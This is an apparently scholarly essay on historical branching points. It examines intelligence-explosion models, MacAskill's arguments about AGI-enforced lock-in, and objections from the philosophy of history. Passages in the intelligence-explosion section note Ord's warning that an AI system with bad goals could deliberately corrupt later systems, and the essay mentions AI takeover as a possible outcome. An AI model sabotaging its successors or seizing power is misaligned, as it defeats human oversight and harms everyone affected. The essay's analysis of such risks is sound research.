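Grossetti suggests that surprises spread further when activities are closely tied together. A sudden slump in one market, for example, can become a general crisis if many other markets depend on it. Van der Leeuw similarly claims that the whole world is growing more sensitive. The models support this idea only in some circumstances.

Suppose two countries each follow the Brock–Durlauf model with an internal coupling of 1.5, and people in each country also give some weight to what people in the other do. If that weight is 0.1, one country can settle near +0.81 and the other near −0.81, and stay there. If it is more than about 0.3, opposite outcomes don't last and both countries end up on the same side. Closer ties can therefore turn two separate branching points into a shared one, which is what the test of scope requires. But the shared outcome is harder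 to reverse, because there is no longer a country on the other side to support people who want to change.

Better communication doesn't always produce this kind of coupling. People who know what others are doing may want to do something else, as when a farmer plants tea because the neighbours all grow coffee. In the model this makes J negative, and an even split is then the only equilibrium. The strength of coupling also differs from one choice to another. Computers all over the world use the same internet protocols, while their owners speak thousands of languages. To argue that a particular choice is decisive, one would therefore have to estimate the coupling for that choice, not just show that the world is more connected than it was.

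An event can also affect everyone without people copying one another. Smoke from a nuclear war would spread to countries that took no part in it. The few people who decided to start the war would have so much more influence than others that everyone else's choices would not average out theirs, and they would not need to recruit a quarter of the population. This is the most plausible way for one person's decision to become a turning point for the species. Some writers expect advanced AI to concentrate power in a similar way.

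### A life and a species

Even if humanity can have a branching point, we may learn little about it from studies of individual lives. Researchers can compare thousands of people in those studies, but they can't compare humanity with a similar species that never invented computers. In the same way, the hits in the music experiment would look inevitable to someone who saw only one of its worlds.

Nobody knows at what age a species normally invents writing or nuclear weapons, or what usually happens next. Without a known normal course, it is hard to tell a change of direction from an expected stage of growth.

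The historian David Christian compares human history with the histories of stars, organisms and other species. In Christian's view, all complex things go through a period of emergence, a longer and more stable period, and a breakdown. A new species usually multiplies until it has filled its niche and then stops growing. Humans instead kept moving into new niches and eventually made their own. Christian attributes this to collective learning, the ability to share knowledge so well that it accumulates across generations. On this view, studying human history is like reading the biography of a child, because all of it so far belongs to one unusually long period of emergence.

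This is a sensible place to look for comparisons, but they don't help us much in predicting what comes next. Almost anything that begins and ends could fit the three phases, which can last for hours or billions of years. Christian also emphasises how unlike other species we are, which makes those species a poor guide. Slower growth could mean that humanity was maturing or about to collapse, and Christian takes both possibilities seriously. The comparison may help people imagine several futures, but it can't show that a small cause would decide between them.

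Other people can also observe a person's life from outside, but everyone who writes the history of humanity is part of humanity. Historians judge past changes partly by values that those changes helped to create. Someone may regard the rise of cities as progress because they grew up in one. Historians can go beyond humanity's own account by using ice cores and buried pollen, which nobody created to justify anything. But this evidence is much better at showing what changed than whether the change mattered.

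Finally, a person who hesitates between two jobs eventually takes one, whereas a species has no single chooser and may not even have consistent preferences. Suppose a third of humanity ranks three futures A, B, C, another third ranks them B, C, A, and the last third ranks them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet discovered that majority preferences can form a cycle like this. They then don't identify one future that humanity wants, even though each person has a clear ranking.

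The best reply is to drop the comparison with a biography but keep the idea of a branching point. A magnet has no biography and makes no choices, but it can still end up pointing either way. Without comparable cases or outside observers, a civilisation's branching point is hard to detect, but it may still exist. Populations can also act without a single decision-maker. By 2009, for example, every UN member state had ratified the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

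This reply works, but anyone who gives up the comparison can no longer use research on marriage, work or military service to support a claim about humanity. Such a claim then has to rest on evidence about coupling, unequal power and the stability of whole societies.

### Choices that change a society's values

The comparison may partly hold, because a society, like a person, could face one of L. A. Paul's transformative choices. Suppose its members vote on whether parents may alter the personalities of their future children. Whichever way they vote, later generations may be glad of the result, just as the people who become vampires in Paul's example are glad to be vampires. Their approval therefore couldn't show which choice was better.

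The problem is harder for a society in one respect. A woman who decides to have a child will live with the result herself, but when a society makes a choice that takes a century to unfold, most of the voters will die before the results are clear, and the people who live with those results will have had no vote. Richard Pettigrew's question of how to weigh present values against future ones then becomes a question of how much one group of people may decide for another.

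However, a society can learn from others in a way that Paul's chooser can't. A government usually cares less about what a change feels like from the inside than about its effects on crime, health or political freedom, and it can observe those effects in a country that goes first. This works only while some countries are able to wait. If the first country gains a large military or economic advantage, the others may have to follow before they know how the change turned out.

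## Arguments that advanced AI would set a lasting course

Some writers expect the first country or company with advanced AI to gain this kind of advantage, because AI could speed up its own development. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Designing machines is intellectual work, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

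Repeated improvement need not be explosive, however. If the first machine designs one that is 10 per cent better, and each later improvement is half as large as the one before, no machine in the series will be more than about 21 per cent better than the first.

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine is then 10 per cent more capable than the last, 25 improvements produce a machine almost eleven times as capable as the first. His evidence was that Alan Turing designed a computer and the average person does not, although Turing's design ability was only a little different from the average person's. The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this is a single observation from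 the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. It also concerns skill at design rather than intelligence, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still designed no computers.

### When research speeds up and when it fizzles

More recent work replaces Chalmers's thesis with a quantity that researchers can try to measure. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider a time when AI systems do all the research on AI software and the stock of computers stays fixed. In their simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers make the software twice as efficient, so the same computers can then run two researchers. The table follows two versions of the example. In the first, each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the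 one before, and in the second it takes one and a half times as many.

| Doubling | Researchers | Papers needed, first version | Months | Papers needed, second version | Months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in both versions. Progress slows in the first because the number of papers needed grows faster than the number of researchers, and it speeds up in the second because the number of papers needed grows more slowly than the number of researchers. Taken literally, the second version implies infinite progress after eight months.

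In general, the pace of progress depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software capability doubles when total research input doubles. (This r is unrelated to the one in the bifurcation equation.) Progress accelerates if r is above 1, slows if r is below 1, and stays steady if r is 1. In the simplest case, each doubling of capability takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

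Suppose the first doubling takes a month. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, and five of them take about 300 days. If r is 3, each takes 63 per cent as long as the last, and five take about 73 days. Five doublings multiply capability by 32, so even a slowing process could change a great deal in its first year.

The best current estimates are above 1, though the true value could be below 1. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from three fields of AI research. Their group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. With average values for the three fields, each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress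 is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

For two of the three fields, though, the range of plausible values extends well below 1. The average also implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output, whereas economists usually assume that people working on the same problems at the same time duplicate some of the work. If doubling the researchers only doubled their output and r stayed the same, the 17 months would become about 23. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who made the estimates, had to measure research effort by counting the people who published papers in each field. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they attribute the experts' disagreement to flawed data and models.

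### Harder ideas and slow machines

Thorstad thinks that people who expect an intelligence explosion underrate how quickly good ideas run out. After adjusting for inflation, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Chip makers doubled the capacity of their chips about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but they had to increase their research effort 18-fold to do it.

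The threshold at r = 1 already allows for this difficulty, and the chip figures exceed it. Capacity doubled about 21 times in those 43 years while research effort doubled about four times, which gives an r of about 5. For researchers alone, r would be lower, because the money also bought equipment. Chip progress still didn't explode, because the chips weren't doing the research.

Thorstad's argument is stronger on how long an acceleration could last. An estimate of r is based on improvements that people have already made, much as Turing's success is evidence about one early moment. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits, and nobody knows how far away those limits are.

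One slow step can also hold up everything else. If nine tenths of a program's work becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth stays the same, the program runs only ten times as fast. In AI research the slow step might be experiments, which need computers as well as ideas. Tom Davidson applies a standard economic formula to this problem in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* If computing power (K) and research labour (L) have equal weight, the pace of progress is

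(½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ shows how easily one input can replace the other. With K fixed at 1 and ρ at −0.2, a hundred times as much labour makes progress six times as fast, and unlimited labour makes it only 32 times as fast. With ρ at −1, the limit is twice as fast.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined how AI research depends on computing power. Chan and colleagues take the result to mean that better software alone can't produce an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they must, since researchers can already learn something about large models from very small ones.

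Each round of improvement also takes time, and training a leading model can take three months or more. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) proves that capability can reach infinity by a given date only if the rounds shrink towards zero quickly enough. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who worked twice as fast after every doubling of computer speed. If the first doubling took two years and each later one took half as long as the last, speed would become infinite after four years. But if no round can be shorter than a week, only about 200 fit into four years, and each adds a finite amount. Speed would therefore stay finite, though it could still grow faster than exponentially.

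Thorstad also doubts that exponential growth in computing hardware means exponential growth in intelligence. The best chips of 2022 had about 33 million times as many transistors as those of 1972, but few people would call them 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. He invited his opponents to name a relevant measure that does grow exponentially. They now have one in the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, which has doubled about every three months since 2024. Converting this growth into a number of extra researchers requires a further assumption, and Chan and colleagues admit that theirs is questionable.

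A sharp acceleration lasting a year or two therefore seems quite possible, but the claim that it would continue through many thousandfold improvements needs much better evidence.

### Why speed does not make a fork

In each of these models, r and the starting point determine a single path for software, so none of them has a branching point. Whether software progress explodes or fizzles out depends on which side of 1 r falls, and r depends mainly on how hard the remaining problems are, which an accident in one laboratory can't change. Governments could deliberately alter the pace. Eth and Davidson suggest that they might aim for steady growth, or alternate between tightening and relaxing the rules as they did during the COVID pandemic.

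Acceleration can still help produce a branching point, because it magnifies differences between competitors. If software doubles every 4.5 months, a developer with a three-month lead has software about 1.6 times as good as its rival's. If progress becomes ten times as fast, the same three-month lead makes its software about 100 times as good. Ord thinks this would make it more likely that one competitor takes everything. He also warns that a single AI system with bad goals could deliberately corrupt all later systems.

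But a developer can lose its lead if its rivals copy or buy the technology, or if they all reach the same physical limit. In the second case, a rival three months behind catches up three months after the leader reaches the limit. A temporary lead decides the long-run future only if the leader uses it to do something that the others can't undo later, so the argument must include a reason to think such an action is possible.

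### What lock-in means

The philosopher William MacAskill looks for that reason in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He takes his definition of lock-in from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. In *AGI and Lock-in*, they call a feature of society locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.)

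A feature of a civilisation can be locked in even if it keeps changing. For example, if the United States or China came to dominate the world after AGI arrived, its system of government might change many times, but the range of possible futures could still be much narrower than before.

This definition also covers events that aren't branching points. Opening a sealed letter reduces uncertainty about what it says, but the words were fixed long before. MacAskill therefore looks for effects that could easily not have happened had history gone differently, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably make the future better or worse. The first two conditions are close to the tests of alternatives and persistence. The third matters to anyone who wants to influence the future, but an event could be a branching point without meeting it.

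Hardly anything in human history has lasted in this way, so MacAskill has to explain why the future would be different. He compares history to a roulette ball, which bounces around and then settles in one slot. He thinks societies have kept changing because people couldn't control what came after them and because unexpected events upset their plans, and that advanced technology could remove both causes.

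### How someone could fix the future in place

A dominant power that wanted to preserve a constitution for ever could train an AGI to understand and enforce it, give that AGI authority over all military and police robots, and store copies in many places. The working copies would learn and change, so officials would sometimes restart the original and have it check them. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of the people who drafted the US Constitution and asking them what they meant. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way, if each could verify how the other's machines would behave. This assumes that developers can give an AGI a precise goal and confirm that the AGI has kept it, which they can't yet do reliably.

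Very long lives would remove another limit on rulers. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind into a computer in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with more copies. A ruler who preferred to die could leave power to successors designed to hold particular values. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems with goals chosen by their makers. A dictatorship over such minds might not need a secret police, because its subjects would sincerely support it.

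Designed successors could freeze the values of a free society too. If moral views improve partly because children disagree with their parents, parents who could choose their children's views might stop that improvement without meaning to.

People might also redesign themselves. A believer could choose to be certain of a religion whatever the evidence. Some preferences would be self-preserving. Someone who wanted to obey a particular teacher, and also wanted to go on wanting to obey, would see no reason to remove either desire.

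The other mechanisms reduce the chance that something unexpected upsets the arrangement. At technological maturity, a society has discovered essentially everything it could, so no new invention can overturn its order. A single world power would have no foreign rivals. If defence became much easier than attack, even a weak state could keep what it had.

MacAskill thinks strong defence would matter most in space. If nobody can capture a defended star system, the first division of the stars could last indefinitely. That division might also happen early, since he estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total output would be enough to send small probes to every star system in the galaxy at close to the speed of light. Allocating star systems first come, first served would favour whoever was most powerful at that moment, while auctioning them would favour whoever was richest.

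Technological maturity and strong defence would preserve a good arrangement as readily as a bad one. Which arrangement lasts would depend on who holds power, and what they want, when these conditions arrive.

### Escape velocity and the one-third estimate

A world government would not need all these technologies when it took power. If it could hold on for 10 years, it might use that time to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks it may already be achievable.

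The argument works only if the yearly risk of losing power keeps falling. If each stage is twice as long as the last, a government with a 95 per cent chance of surviving each stage would have a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten, or 10,230 years. But its yearly risk would have to halve with each new stage. A government with a constant risk of just 0.1 per cent a year would have about one chance in 28,000 of lasting that long.

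MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the long-run future will be either good or bad, with even odds today. If events this century moved the chance of a good future to either 79 or 21 per cent, the variance would fall by a third. It would fall by the same amount on average if this century had a one-in-three chance of settling the matter completely and otherwise settled nothing.

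So the estimate leaves most of the uncertainty unresolved, and it is compatible with one decisive event or with hundreds of minor ones. It is MacAskill's personal judgement, not derived from a model in the essay. In *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, Forethought's summary of the essay, he also puts the chance that an intelligence explosion begins within ten years at more than one in three. Readers who think an explosion much less likely should probably expect a smaller fall in variance.

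### Whether the effects wash out

MacAskill wrote the essay to answer people who think that the effects of almost any action eventually fade. They see extinction as the exception because it is permanent, and conclude that preventing it is the only dependable way to influence the distant future.

MacAskill questions the exception. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would build a technological civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years before the earth becomes uninhabitable. If none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. If both chances were one half, there would be a one-in-four chance that the region stayed empty.

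A takeover by AI fits the exception even less well, since the AI systems would probably go on to build a civilisation. A sceptic who calls that outcome worse has to compare the values of two distant civilisations. MacAskill sees no good reason to allow that comparison but forbid one between a world led by the United States and a world led by China. This is a fair point, but a sceptic could also be consistent by refusing both comparisons.

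None of this shows that political arrangements would last. That depends on whether the mechanisms would work, and no society has tried them.

### Competition and drift

The economist Robin Hanson, who described history as a series of growth modes, had already criticised an earlier version of the argument. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he argues that immortality doesn't fix anyone's values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, but it still decays and people keep rewriting it. He adds that immortality doesn't bring power, since bacteria compete all the time even though biologists thought until recently that individual bacteria were immortal.

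The 2025 essay gives a partial answer. Unlike a city, which can't consult its founders, an institution run by AGI could restart an exact copy of its first version and check for drift. But a copy made in 2040 would have to learn a lot of history before it could judge a dispute in 2400, and that learning could cause the kind of drift the check is meant to catch.

Competition is a more serious problem for the claim about branching. Hanson distinguishes two ways values might stop changing. One power could take over the world and impose its own, or many competitors could evolve until the values best suited to survival were most common everywhere. The second result might last just as long, but it needn't depend on how the competition started. For early choices to matter, something has to stop the competition before it erases them. MacAskill's best candidate is strong defence, because states that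 can't be conquered can keep values that would lose in open competition.

Hanson doubts that a single power would take over. He thinks this would require one AI system to race ahead of everyone else, which he has long considered unlikely. He adds that even a power that ruled the earth would face alien competitors in about a billion years. That rules out permanent control, but a billion years is long enough for any sensible test of persistence.

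### Knowing which way to push

Finding a branching point doesn't help much if nobody can tell which branch is better. Suppose an action has a 55 per cent chance of moving the world onto the better branch and a 45 per cent chance of moving it onto the worse one. On average, it is worth only a tenth as much as an action that is certain to move the world onto the better one.

In his book, MacAskill proposed that humanity put off irreversible decisions during a "long reflection", which might take centuries, and suggested international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. Hanson replies that an authority strong enough to limit competition in this way could cause the very lock-in it was meant to prevent. MacAskill had recognised part of this problem when he wrote that people must lock in some institutions to avoid a more thorough lock-in of values. Chan and colleagues see a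 similar danger in rules for AI, since a government that can slow down research could use that power against every company except one it favours.

It is hard to see how avoiding a permanent world dictatorship could be a mistake. MacAskill argues that dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic, and that they never have to listen to an opposing argument. Treaties enforced by AGI are much harder to judge, because the same treaty might both prevent a war and preserve an unjust border for a million years.

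### Lock-in and the four tests

Lock-in would meet the test of persistence in a way that the Cuban missile crisis couldn't, because a government with enforcers that never change or die might need to win power only once. It would be the last, or nearly the last, of Maxwell's singular points. The claim that lock-in would persist has the least evidence of any part of the argument, because every past regime depended on people who aged and changed their minds.

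The test of alternatives is easier to meet at first, because governments and AI companies want different things and several of them could plausibly come out ahead. Whether these differences would last depends on the answer to Hanson's question about competition.

The arguments are weaker on sensitivity. Most of MacAskill's mechanisms start from a person or country that already has enormous power, which may come from decades of investment in chips, energy and skilled people. A month's delay at one laboratory would matter if two rivals were almost level, because acceleration would magnify the difference, but it would matter very little if one were years ahead. A hidden flaw in an early system could also have vast effects if that system designed its successors, though engineers might still be able to remove the flaw if they found it in the second or third generation.

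Advanced AI would set a lasting course for the whole species only if one power dominated or every power accepted the same binding treaty. If one country locked in its own constitution and others did not, it would set only its own course.

Even if lock-in passed all four tests, the arrival of AI might not be the branching point. MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States may already have shaped the very long-run future, if the liberal values they wrote into the Constitution survive until AGI can enforce them. In that case, the founders chose between values in 1787, and AGI would only make their choice permanent more than two centuries later.

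## Objections from the philosophy of history

Whether anyone could lock in a government for ever depends on inventions that don't exist yet, such as a reliable way to check that an AI system has kept its original goals. Predictions about lock-in are therefore open to an argument the philosopher Karl Popper made against older prophecies, especially Marx's.

Popper (1972), in *La miseria del historicismo* (the Spanish edition of *The Poverty of Historicism*), used "historicism" to mean the view that social science should predict the course of history by finding its underlying laws, rhythms or trends. He dedicated the book to the victims of the belief in inexorable laws of historical destiny. A reviewer complained in *Historical Laws* that it was often unclear whose theory Popper was attacking, and Popper said he had built arguments for historicism that no historicist had made. But some writers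 on the singularity hold views close to the one he described. Vinge, for instance, wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will.

### Tomorrow's knowledge

In a 1957 preface, Popper argued, on what he considered strictly logical grounds, that nobody can predict the course of history. His premises were that the growth of knowledge strongly influences that course and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. He also concluded that there can be no historical counterpart of theoretical physics.

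The sociologist Dunning, in *In Defense of Developmental Sociology*, points out that the first premise is a claim about the world, so the refutation doesn't rest on logic alone. A crude Marxist who thought ideas merely reflected economic conditions could deny the premise. People who expect a technological singularity can hardly deny it, since they think discoveries will transform everything.

The second premise is plausible because predicting a discovery in full detail amounts to making it. Someone who could write down today a proof that a mathematician will find in 2040 would already have the proof. Popper also argued that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a machine, can predict its own future results, because it can complete the calculation only after the results have arrived. He extended this to whole societies of people who predict one another. An outsider who already has the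 knowledge may do better, as when a teacher predicts what a class will know by June. A machine far more capable than people might predict human discoveries in the same way, but it could not predict its own discoveries like this.

Dunning's best reply is that Popper failed to separate the content of knowledge from its form. People can often predict what kind of knowledge is coming without knowing the details. Chip makers planned for decades around a regular doubling of capacity, although they didn't know which inventions would make each doubling possible. Dunning adds that we can project a trend forward if we have reason to think the conditions behind it will continue.

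Popper accepted that trends exist, but he thought historicists overlooked the conditions that trends depend on and couldn't imagine those conditions changing. In a passage reprinted in Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism*, he observes that Marx's trend towards accumulating machinery and other means of production would hardly survive a rapid fall in population. The population curve that pointed to November 2026 failed because one of its conditions, family size, changed.

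### One caterpillar

Popper also argued that there can be no law of social development, because a proposed law has to be tested on new cases and human society has developed only once. Someone who had only ever seen one caterpillar couldn't predict that it would turn into a butterfly, however carefully they watched it. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper thought this was possible only because the solar system, unlike human society, is isolated, stable and repetitive.

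Dunning denies that the process is unique. Sociologists study structures, such as tribes and feudal states, and these recur even if no two events are alike. He also argues that having only one case would prevent anyone from testing whether a law governs it, but wouldn't show that no law does.

Both objections are fair, and the independent origins of farming in at least 11 regions support the first. But a singularity would happen once, to a world whose parts are all connected, so the caterpillar is a good comparison for it. The comparison counts equally against anyone who is sure that a singularity can't happen.

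### What Popper leaves standing

The claim that a branching point is coming agrees with Popper in denying that history has a fixed destination. But people who expect a branch often believe that history is predetermined before or after it. Vinge thought the singularity was unavoidable, and MacAskill thinks one arrangement might last almost indefinitely after the branch.

Popper's argument is a stronger objection to the first belief than to the second. He ruled out only predictions of events that new knowledge might influence. At what MacAskill calls technological maturity, knowledge no longer grows, so the argument no longer applies. People living then might be able to predict their own distant future, but people living now can't predict it, because they don't know what a mature technology would allow. A discovery in 2040 might make permanent rule impossible, for example by giving every small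 group a cheap defence against any army.

The argument therefore weakens both the claim that a branch is coming and any claim about which branch people will take. It weakens the second more, because predicting the branch requires knowledge of the small causes as well as of the technology. It doesn't refute either claim if supporters state it conditionally. Popper regarded predictions of the form "if X happens, Y will happen" as ordinary science, and a forecaster can still say that if one government acquires machines able to enforce its laws indefinitely, who controls that government will matter for a very long time.

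Al-Amoudi (2023), in *Ontological unpredictability*, reports a similar proposal from the sociologist Douglas Porpora, who recommends making fallible predictions about what may happen if nobody changes course. Such predictions can guide action even though the action may make them false. For example, a warning about a dangerous branching point succeeds if people heed it and the branching point never occurs.

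### What nobody could write in 1618

The philosopher Arthur Danto raised a different difficulty, about descriptions. He imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows everything that happens, even in other people's minds, at the moment it happens, and writes it all down at once. In May 1618 the Chronicler could record that Protestant nobles had thrown two governors and a secretary out of a window in Prague, but couldn't write "The Thirty Years War began today", because the war's length lay in the future.

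Danto used the term "narrative sentence" for a sentence that describes one event by referring to a later one. "The turning point of human history" works the same way, as Abbott found for turning points in single lives. If MacAskill is right about the American founders, nobody can yet say whether their meeting in 1787 was such a turning point, because the answer depends on whether some future AI system enforces what they wrote.

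People may also lack the concept they need to recognise a change. *What did Danto show?* uses the example of Charles Darwin, who searched a Welsh valley for fossils with the geologist Adam Sedgwick in 1831. They examined the rocks with extreme care but noticed none of the scratches and perched boulders left by a glacier. Darwin later wrote that these signs were at least as plain as the remains of a burnt-down house. Unlike the missing facts in the Prague example, which lay in the future, this evidence was already in view. Today's records may likewise contain evidence of a change that nobody has yet learned to describe.

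Danto thought that considerations like these made knowledge of future history impossible. Haddock, in *Danto's Dialectic*, examines two arguments for this and finds both inadequate. One is that statements about the future aren't yet true, and nobody can know something that isn't true. This depends on a disputed theory of time. On a rival view, "Argentina will invade the Falkland Islands", said in December 1980, means that Argentina invades at some time after that date, which was true all along. Even if Danto's theory is correct, people can still make sensible forecasts, just as a bookmaker can offer sensible odds on a race before there is any fact about who will win.

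The other argument is that we often can't know a forecast is true, because people could easily make it false. If I believe that you will resign on Friday, but you could easily resign on Thursday, I don't know that you will resign on Friday, even if you do. Haddock accepts this but thinks it applies to a fairly narrow range of beliefs. The range is probably wider for advanced AI, since a few companies and governments could make many forecasts false by changing their plans. But the argument rules out only knowledge, and a forecast can be well supported without being known to be true.

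Mink, another philosopher of history, showed how much our ability to predict an event depends on how we describe it. One can predict that a famine will cause migration, but not how many people will leave, when, or where they will go. Similarly, someone might reasonably predict that machines will do most scientific research but be unable to predict what later historians will find important about it.

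The difficulty is also smaller for branching points than for turning points, because people can recognise that several outcomes are possible before one occurs. On 27 October 1962, Kennedy's advisers could know that both war and peace were possible, and they would have been right whatever happened next. They couldn't know how long either result would last. Danto's argument therefore applies mainly to the test of persistence, and much less to the tests of alternatives and sensitivity.

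Some philosophers think that people can partly overcome this limit. Alasdair MacIntyre and David Carr argued that we live our lives as stories and anticipate how they will look in retrospect. Van den Akker replies in *Knowledge and Narrative* that nobody can understand an action through consequences that haven't yet occurred. He seems right about the consequences, but anticipating them can still change what people do. Leaders who believe they are living through the decisive years may take risks they would otherwise refuse.

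### Slow history

The French historian Fernand Braudel doubted that events deserve so much attention. In his 1949 history of the Mediterranean, he described mountains, climates and sea routes that hardly change, economies and societies that change over generations, and battles and treaties that pass quickly. He compared events to foam carried by much stronger tides.

The battle of Lepanto illustrates Braudel's point. In October 1571 a Christian fleet destroyed most of the Ottoman fleet, and people across Europe celebrated a decisive victory. The Ottomans built a new fleet within a year, and in 1573 Venice made peace and gave up Cyprus. He did think the victory mattered, because it ended the belief that the Ottomans were unbeatable, but it didn't change who could afford to build ships.

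This is a good reason to distrust any claim that rests on how dramatic an event was. It doesn't rule out branching points, because slow conditions can themselves create them, as r and h do in the bifurcation equation. A historian of slow change could agree that the effects of events usually fade and still expect a few events to matter when conditions are finely balanced.

Technology can also alter conditions that Braudel treated as nearly permanent. For centuries ships took weeks to cross the Atlantic, but a missile can do it in half an hour. Supporters of the singularity claim that machines would change even the slowest-changing conditions, including how long people live and how quickly they think. If they are right, Braudel's distinction would give no reason to expect the effects to fade, though it would still be a reason to ask which slow conditions had changed and by how much.

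### Who draws the breaks

Historians also disagree about where one period ends and another begins. Textbooks often start modern history around 1500 for Europe, with the Opium War of 1839–42 for China, and with the Meiji Restoration of 1868 for Japan. The medievalist Jacques Le Goff argued that Europe's Middle Ages lasted until the middle of the eighteenth century. The boundaries depend on whose history is being told as much as on the region. In a 1977 essay, the historian Joan Kelly asked whether women had a Renaissance, and argued that Italian noblewomen lost freedom during that period while men's opportunities widened.

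The same problem arises when the evidence is physical. In March 2024 geologists voted down a proposal to define a new epoch, the Anthropocene, beginning in 1952. Opponents accepted that nuclear tests had left plutonium in sediments worldwide, but objected that people had been transforming the planet for much longer, and at different times in different places.

Historical breaks can be real even when their dates are disputed. Growing up is real, although the legal age of adulthood, 18 in many countries, could have been set at 17 or 20. But the disputes make it doubtful that a technological event would be a single turning point for everything. AI might transform research in 2030, medicine in 2040 and family life hardly at all. Someone who expects a single break should therefore name several measures in advance and predict that they will all change direction at about the same time.

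Periods tell us even less about branching, since a boundary marks only a difference between before and after.

### Change without precedent

The objections so far assume that a singularity would be another event in human history. Simon, a theorist of history, questions this assumption in *History in Times of Unprecedented Change*. He argues that since the Enlightenment, Western societies have mostly understood history as development, in which the condition of a single subject, such as humanity or freedom, changes over time. Since 1945, he argues, they have also come to expect changes that would not develop out of anything earlier. His main examples are nuclear war, runaway climate change and a technological singularity.

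Simon describes a singularity as a change that replaces the subject itself. A firm's condition changes when it grows, but if it closes and a different firm moves into the building, there is a new subject. A singularity might leave the world to beings that had never been human, so it would not be a further stage in a history of human progress.

If Simon is right, "turning point" is the wrong term, because whatever turns must still exist afterwards. A person who marries and gives up crime is still the same person, whereas the trajectory of a species replaced by machines ends. The objection doesn't apply to "branching point", since humanity might continue on one branch and disappear on another.

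Simon uses these ideas to describe what people expect, and says that his argument doesn't depend on whether the events will happen. His work is therefore evidence of how modern people think about the future, and can't show that a singularity would break with the past. Not everyone who expects a singularity sees it as such a break, either. Kurzweil placed it on a smooth curve that runs through six epochs, which is a thoroughly developmental view of history. Simon (2019) observes in *The Transformation of Historical Time* that enthusiasts for human enhancement often claim to continue the Enlightenment's project of improvement while also promising to overcome the limits of human biology.

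*Why the Anthropocene Has No History* (Simon, 2017) argues that long histories can do harm, because the further back historians trace a danger, the more ordinary and less urgent it seems. This can happen, but it needn't. A doctor can trace a heart condition to childhood and still treat it as urgent.

Riebeling (2021), in *Strange Futures, New Subjects*, praises Simon's book as groundbreaking but thinks it raises questions about politics, continuity and rupture. Continuity is the hardest of these for Simon. Today's AI systems learn from human writing, and companies and governments with familiar commercial and military interests decide how to use them. The atomic bomb was also unprecedented, yet historians can explain much of what governments did with it from older rivalries. Almost any event is new under one description and familiar under another. If advanced AI had no precedent under any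 description, past evidence couldn't show that it would be harmless, but nobody would have grounds for calling it decisive either.

Critics have also questioned Simon's claim that even the brightest of these prospects are inherently dystopian. His reason is that a future beyond human understanding is also beyond human control. But people can sometimes control what they don't understand. For example, most passengers decide where to go without understanding how an aircraft flies.

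### Many paths or one event

Philosophers of contingency offer a more precise way to ask whether an outcome could have been different. In a 1997 paper, Yemima Ben-Menahem treated contingency and necessity as matters of degree. An outcome is close to necessary if many different paths lead to it, and highly contingent if a small change would have prevented it. Suppose we could restart a century from a hundred slightly different states. If 98 of them led to a world war, the war was nearly necessary, whatever set it off, but if only three did, it depended on particular events.

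Whether an event is a branching point depends on how one describes the outcome. Al-Amoudi noticed that people called the COVID-19 pandemic almost unavoidable but also blamed it on a chance event such as contact between a bat and a pangolin in a market, and that few writers addressed this tension. Ben-Menahem's account can remove it, since many paths may have led to some pandemic in the early twenty-first century, while the emergence of this virus in that year depended on one accident.

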